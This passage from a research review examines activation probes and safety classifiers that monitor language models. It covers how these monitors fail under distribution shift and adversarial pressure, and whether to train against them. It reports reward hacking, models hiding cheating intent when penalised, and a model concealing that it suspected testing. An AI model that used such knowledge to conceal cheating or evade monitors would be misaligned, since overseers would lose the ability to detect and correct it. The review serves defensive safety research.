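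The examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that training hadn't fixed. In Pathak and Dufour's experiment, by contrast, classifiers trained only on the latest images missed older ones. The results probably differ because the final classifier here was trained on the earlier examples as well.

The remaining failures seemed milder, with injuries implied rather than described. This is weak evidence, because one researcher rated ten examples per classifier, and members of the research team could still write more blatant examples that got past the classifiers.

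### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Recent safety classifiers have often done badly on attacks unlike their training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B, a model that screens prompts, caught 72% of plainly harmful prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% of three sets of disguised ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on 1,300 public test prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones. The public prompts may have been in its training data, which would have inflated the 91.0%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap of the models tested, at 6.5 points.

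Other detectors transferred almost perfectly to kinds of attack missing from their training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions. Its designers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family with no false alarms. In *BASIS* (2026), activation probes trained on one of six types of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page) also recognised the other five. But none of these injections were adapted to the probe, and attacks in a fixed collection may share features that a new attacker would not reproduce.

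Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text lengths and position in the conversation were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test of these probes, without using the model's activations. A probe can therefore score well on this test even if it has learned little about injections.

A few projects train the detector and an adversary together. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) is the closest to a GAN. It uses DPO to train a generator to write examples that the classifier gets wrong, then trains the classifier on those examples. *DataSentinel* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to detect prompt injections, using a minimax objective that accounts for adaptive attackers. The detector worked well against both existing and adaptive attacks when the text contained injected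 instructions, but this result doesn't cover other forms of attack.

*FORK* (2026) follows this process over several rounds, starting from an initial guardrail and alternating four updates to an attacker with four to the guardrail. It tested every version of the attacker against every version of the guardrail. After the second guardrail update, the average attack success rate was 64 percentage points lower than with no guardrail. Later guardrail updates brought no overall improvement, and the rate stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Each later attacker update raised the success rate against the current guardrail by 1.6 to 4.7 points. This looks like a standoff, without the growing swings of an unstable GAN. The tests reused the 65 training cases, so they show how training went, not how the guardrail would perform on new cases.

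The most useful comparison for monitors comes from *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026), a study of detectors of online influence campaigns. The researchers froze four finished detectors and trained new agents to evade each one, using five new random seeds and three starting points. The table gives the share of agents' activity that each detector missed in its worst case.

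| How the detector was trained | Worst miss rate against new agents |
|---|---|
| On a fixed set of examples | 0.81 |
| In alternation with one type of agent | 0.64 |
| On a population of agents, in random order | 0.37 |
| The full method, with a population and a curriculum | 0.23 |

Alternating updates helped, but training on a varied population helped much more. The full method's detector never missed more than half the time against any new agent during training.

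### False alarms

A detector can become harder to fool simply by flagging more. Kale and Vishwanath found that standard injection probes flagged 41% to 80% of conversations with no injection, and 92% to 98% of harmless text formatted like an injection. They added matched harmless examples to the training data, such as the same conversation without the injection. Across six models, in applications the probe had seen in training, false alarms fell to 4% to 27% on ordinary conversations and 3% to 16% on the look-alikes. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probes caught a median of 95% of the injections that had fooled the model, up from 91% without the new examples. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection depended on the model and the threshold.

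*DARWIN* (2026) uses this idea in adversarial training. Its adversary disguises both harmless and harmful prompts, so the guard can't succeed by classifying every disguised prompt as harmful.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe separated plainly harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933. With its threshold set to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. A second probe, at an earlier layer, was better at telling two harmless collections apart (AUROC 0.866) than at detecting harm (0.643), so it mostly detected the topic.

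Probes fitted without adversarial examples are a weak starting point. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) used only ordinary runs to fit probes that detect wrong actions by models using software tools. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was given instructions meant to override its own, three simple measures of the model's uncertainty ranked its errors better than the probe did.

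### Hardened reward models

Researchers have hardened reward models and then trained policies against them, which is close to what developers would do with a monitor. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to find replies that fooled a reward model, added them to its training data, and found that the new reward model was harder to hack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained two Llama models with ordinary and hardened reward models. The policies trained with hardened reward models tended to stay closer to their reference model, and another language model preferred their answers. Preference did not differ significantly between medium and high strengths of adversarial training.

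*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to hardening an activation monitor. One policy searches for weaknesses in a frozen reward model, and an auditor learns to recognise the resulting replies from the reward model's activations. An auditor trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others. As with the frozen-copy reward, the policy can change the auditor's input only by changing the text it writes, so the result is only weak evidence about a monitor that reads the policy's own activations.

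### Refitting on the policy's own outputs

Refitting a monitor on a policy's recent outputs is a form of adversarial training, with the policy as the adversary. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the refits changed behaviour far more than DPO on a paired version of the same data. DPO left Mistral's harmfulness under the prefill attack at 0.66. But the refits reused the same completions, so the monitor was never trained on a new kind of harmful reply.

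Using recent outputs would fix this but create a labelling problem. A small change to an image leaves its label the same, but a policy can write anything, so something other than the monitor has to decide which new outputs are harmful. If the monitor supplied the labels, each refit would train it to repeat its existing mistakes.

The probe's training set should also keep its old examples when recent outputs are added, because harmful outputs become rare when training goes well. At a rate of 1%, a thousand new replies contain about ten positives, which a probe with thousands of weights can memorise. The experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, and those on influence campaigns, also support training on a varied collection rather than on the latest opponent alone. The collection should include harmless outputs that closely resemble the harmful ones, to reduce false alarms.

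A high AUROC on recent outputs would be weak evidence that the monitor is robust. The policy changes only slightly between refits, and a KL penalty may limit the change further. As an adversary, it is more like a single gradient step than a thorough search, and classifiers trained against a single step sometimes had no robustness. A sudden rise in the monitor's accuracy would be a reason to test it harder. The influence-campaign study offers a suitable test, which is to freeze the finished monitor, train new policies against it from several starting points, and measure their behaviour independently.

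## Monitors in use and the dispute over training on them

Even when nobody trains a model against a probe, the probe often loses accuracy under distribution shift, when the data differ from the examples used to fit it. A policy produces such data as it changes during training, so some of a probe's decline may not come from the policy optimising against it. Google and Anthropic now run activation probes on public models, and their tests show how large the loss from distribution shift can be.

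### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations, including harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The test data also included prompts of up to about a million tokens that contained an attack, known jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards), and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

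| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms on harmless multi-turn security talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% | 8% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11% | 2% | 5% | 3% | 14% | 75% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% | 3% |
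| Selected probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% | 20% |

Long prompts degraded the simplest probe the most, because averaging scores across tokens dilutes the signal. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 10, and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt each score −0.1. The average is −0.099, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

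Taking the highest score instead of the average creates the opposite problem. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold by accident, a 1,000-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time. One design that added up the highest scores from 20 scoring directions flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The selected probe is a compromise. A small network transforms each activation and gives it a score $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$. The probe then takes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and reports the highest one:

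$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

A probe that scores windows of tokens is less influenced by a stray token than one that takes a plain maximum, and a short attack still fills a window however long the prompt is. The windowed probe handled long prompts after training only on short ones. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well, but its training cost 22 times as much. The hardest distribution shift for the selected probe was attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

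The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier. When it passed the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. These results informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

The long-prompt failure matters for training experiments because policies often change the length of their replies. In Fel and colleagues' long harmfulness runs, replies to harmful prompts grew until they hit the token limit. That growth alone could make a probe that averages over tokens fail. A fair test therefore needs a control policy trained without the penalty, and both policies should be given the same text. Fel and colleagues had such a control, and the original probe kept working on it. This makes distribution shift a poor explanation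 for the accuracy the original probe lost on policies trained with gradients passing through a probe.

### The probe stage of Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has a linear probe as its first stage. The probe scores each exchange while Claude is still writing (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). If the score crosses a threshold, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

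The probe has to judge a reply before it is complete, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. A reply labelled harmful may open with several harmless sentences, and an ordinary loss would teach the probe to treat those as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight the loss at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

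With $\tau = 1$ and two positions that score −3 and 2, the second gets 99.3% of the weight. The harmless opening therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange increases the loss substantially.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers, none of whom had contributed training data, tried to extract dangerous information. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the attacks. That nearly matched a full language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned as a classifier. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

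The weakness that Cunningham and colleagues mention is that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. They did not measure each kind of shift separately. They also cut the test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the test leaves out the very long prompts that the simple Gemini probes failed on.

For a month from December 2025, the full system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without blocking anything. The probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of those passed on. Testers then spent about 1,700 hours making some 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability. In an earlier two-stage system without a probe, testers found five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000, so finding one is weak evidence that the newer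 system is more robust. The reduction in compute is much clearer, at roughly a factor of eight.

The probe's scores also agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This probably explains why the probe and a text classifier worked better together than two text classifiers did.

### Common cheating and rare examples

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, looks for a model's own misconduct rather than harmful requests. Goodfire computed a direction from the difference in mean activations between sets of simple synthetic code examples. This direction also responds strongly to internet text about gaming a metric, such as a passage on computers designed to do well on speed tests and little else. Probes for this signal caught cheating that monitors of the models' written reasoning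 had missed. Goodfire reports that the probes generalised well beyond their training data, mainly from short synthetic examples to long runs by agents.

The post's headline figure is that three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) hacked the reward in 50% to 96% of their runs on three agentic benchmarks. This range measures the models' behaviour, not the probes' errors. The definition of hacking is broad and includes copying a memorised solution when the model was instructed to solve the problem independently.

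When cheating is this common, a mediocre detector can look excellent. Suppose a probe catches 90% of runs that involve cheating and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. About 95% of its flags are correct if half of all runs involve cheating, but fewer than 2% are correct if only one run in a thousand does.

Rare misbehaviour is also harder to learn from. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) fitted probes on as few as one positive example. The probes had to detect spam emails using activations from Gemma-2-9B, and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK benchmark. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same positives and many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table shows how the extra negatives changed the average results of the five best probes. Recall is the share of positives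 caught when 1% of negatives cause false alarms.

| Test data | Positive examples in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| Text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

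The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarce. They reduced recall on spam text messages, a kind of spam absent from training, probably because they taught the probe what ordinary emails look like, which is of little use for text messages. A monitor refitted on a policy's recent outputs, where harmless replies vastly outnumber harmful ones, may have a similar problem. It may become very good at recognising the policy's current harmless style and lose recall when that style changes.

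Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more positive examples based on the few real ones. Doubling the number this way raised recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the real examples would. Generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the generated text. Some of the generated spam messages were also very similar to one another. This lack of variety, also seen in mode collapse, hurt the probes even though nobody was trying to fool them.

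### The limits of observing monitors in use

These studies give a baseline for distribution shift, but they provide little evidence about how a probe behaves under optimisation. Users put some pressure on a monitor when they change their prompts to get past it, but the model's weights stay the same, so nothing pushes the model to represent harm differently. A probe could work for years on a fixed model and still fail within 50 updates once the model is trained with gradients passed through the probe.

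Developers also rarely know how many cases a monitor in use has missed. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of a million exchanges. If 100 of the million are harmful, the monitor could catch 90 and miss 10, and the other 410 flags would be false alarms. If 1,000 are harmful, it could catch 450 and miss 550, with 50 false alarms. The flag rate is 0.05% in both cases. Reviewing the flagged exchanges would reveal the false alarms but none of the misses.

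Another detector can find some of them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Claude writes a short safety assessment of each conversation after it responds. Within months of its introduction in June 2026, this check had revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This measurement has the same limitation, because it does not account for harmful conversations that the stronger classifier misses.

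Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said in December that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Nothing in this training directly rewards a true description, although the descriptions did become more informative over time. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so.

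Lindsey also explains why the need for such monitors has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers may therefore come to depend on activation monitors before they know how well the monitors work. The British government's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

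### When a penalty favours concealment

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, draws on evolutionary biology to argue that penalizing detected cheating can leave the harder-to-detect forms in place, as an antibiotic can leave resistant bacteria alive. The paper's main argument is a mathematical model in which an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or give up. The agent earns 1 for a successful task and nothing if it is caught cheating. Open cheating is detected with probability $d_O$ and concealed cheating with probability $d_K$. The model subtracts $k$ from the agent's payoff for cheating, a further $c$ for concealing it, and $e$ for honest work.

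| Action | Average payoff under the penalty | With $d_O = 0.9$, $d_K = 0.1$, $k = 0.01$, $c = 0.02$, $e = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | $1 - e$ | 0.95 |
| Open cheating | $1 - d_O - k$ | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | $1 - d_K - c - k$ | 0.87 |
| Giving up on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 |

When the agent knows it can solve a task, honest work earns the highest reward, so the penalty works. Concealed cheating earns the most on unsolvable tasks, unless the monitor catches more than 97% of it. An agent that is unsure will conceal its cheating if it thinks the chance that the task is unsolvable is above about 8%, because the average reward from honest work then falls below 0.87.

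A penalty on top of the lost reward can help, but in this example it would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward. It also works only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work. Jiang and colleagues stopped cheating with a heavy penalty, but their activation monitor still ranked the policy's cheating programs well above its honest ones, so the policy had little to gain from concealment. The model takes $d_K$ as given. It describes what happens if training finds an easy, well-hidden way to cheat, but doesn't estimate how often this happens with language models.

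Hochberg finds two changes that remove the incentive. Developers can make cheating unrewarding whether or not anyone detects it, for instance by repairing the faulty test, or they can reward the agent for correctly reporting that it cannot solve a task. In the example, that reward must be more than 0.87, and developers must check some of the reports so that the agent does not also give up on solvable tasks.

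The paper compares this model with nine published experiments, sorted by whether misbehaviour became hidden or was removed. Six compared training conditions, and in each of these, misbehaviour became hidden under some conditions and was removed under others. The other three reported only concealment, and one of them was on digital organisms. Hochberg does not explain how the nine were chosen, and the list omits several studies in which an activation monitor used as a reward kept working, including those of Jiang and colleagues and of Fel and colleagues. The table therefore shows that both outcomes occur, but its counts cannot be used to judge which is more common.

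A reanalysis of 266 released training runs has clearer inclusion rules. It covers every available run in the standard grid for two coding models trained with penalties from deception probes. Each model earned its reward by passing a visible test, and extra tests showed whether its program worked. Hochberg considered a developer who accepts only models with a low average probe score. Of 119 such models, 75 passed the visible test but failed the extra ones in more than 10% of their responses. Applying the same probe to a frozen copy of the original model as it read the same text eliminated 42 of these 75, so a developer relying on both scores would still have accepted the other 33.

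The same data count against the idea that penalties made matters worse. The next table includes the 29 runs trained without a penalty.

| Penalty weight | Runs where over 30% of responses passed only the visible test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| 1 | 46 of 86 (53%) |
| 3 | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| 10 | 13 of 90 (14%) |

Failures became less common as the penalty increased, and Hochberg states that the runs do not show that penalties increased concealment. Eighteen runs without this penalty, and with a weak or negligible KL penalty, provide a baseline. In all of them, the probe gave the trained model a lower score than the frozen copy, with a median difference of 0.41. Ordinary training had moved the activations away from the probe, so a similar gap in a penalised run does not prove that the penalty caused it.

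To detect concealment, Hochberg recommends a second monitor that isn't used in training or in choosing which model to release. If it catches concealed cheating with probability $d'_K$, and such cheating occurs in a share $\kappa$ of episodes, the two monitors' flag rates differ by $(d'_K - d_K)\,\kappa$. With $d'_K = 0.6$, $d_K = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.3$, the second monitor's flag rate is 15 percentage points higher. This assumes that the two monitors perform equally well on all other episodes. If whatever evades the first monitor also evades the second, their flag rates will match even though the cheating continues.

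### Whether to train on interpretability signals

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, is the best-known statement of the case against such training. It argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on how it reached that output or on the tools they use to inspect it. Developers use those tools to detect misbehavior. Training on their readings rewards anything that produces a good reading, so the tools become uninformative when developers need them most.

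The essay drew on an experiment at OpenAI by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which a model was punished when its written reasoning showed that it was cheating. The model eventually stopped revealing its intent but kept cheating. The researchers concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning and accept the loss in performance. OpenAI has since cited the same risk to explain why it does not change the reward when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample.

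Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the Gemini probes, replied in February 2026 that research on using model internals in training is reasonable and already common among safety researchers. He did not know whether using such methods on leading models would do more good than harm, and saw that as a reason to find out. Interpretability also has many tools, so training against a linear probe might leave others intact. Tom McGrath, a senior author of the Goodfire post, argued more ambitiously for what Goodfire calls intentional design. Developers now choose data and rewards and discover afterwards what the model learned from them. McGrath wants them to use interpretability to see what a model is learning during training and influence it.

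The two sides disagree mainly about how far the danger spreads. The experiments on language models support Mowshowitz where gradients pass through a monitor, since the original probe often stopped working or stopped raising alarms. They also support Nanda, because newly fitted probes usually still found the concept. But a new probe needs labelled examples of the misbehaviour, and developers may have few or none if a model has learned to hide it. A spare monitor also stays independent only while nobody uses it to choose between models, because a developer who trains twenty versions and releases the one with the best score has optimised against that monitor too.

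Training only on outputs does not fully avoid the problem, because whatever grades the outputs is also a monitor with blind spots. Most of the reward hacking described so far arose from such blind spots. Mowshowitz's rule does not prevent this, but it keeps the inspection tools out of training so that developers have some chance of noticing it. However, the unpenalised runs in Hochberg's reanalysis suggest that probes need regular refitting even when they are not used in training.

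The frozen-copy reward falls between the two positions. It breaks Mowshowitz's rule, because it trains on a probe's reading, but it puts no direct pressure on the policy's own activations. A copy rereading the text may miss something that only the original computation contains. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss. They trained monitors to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the original computation, and others read the same model's computation on an altered version of the transcript. On the hint task, monitors that read the original computation had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models. Their advantage over the best alternative was at most 0.014 across all tests, but it was larger on examples where paraphrasing the prompt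 changed the model's behaviour. Losing access to the original computation therefore seems to weaken monitors only slightly on average, though perhaps more in these borderline cases.

Developers can also act on a monitor's findings without adding its score to the loss. Goodfire proposes pausing a run when the probes detect cheating, then repairing the broken environments and impossible tasks that encouraged it. This is close to the first of Hochberg's two remedies, and it would let the model learn from the corrected reward instead of from the probe. Some selection for undetected cheating remains, because developers repair only the flaws that their monitors reveal.
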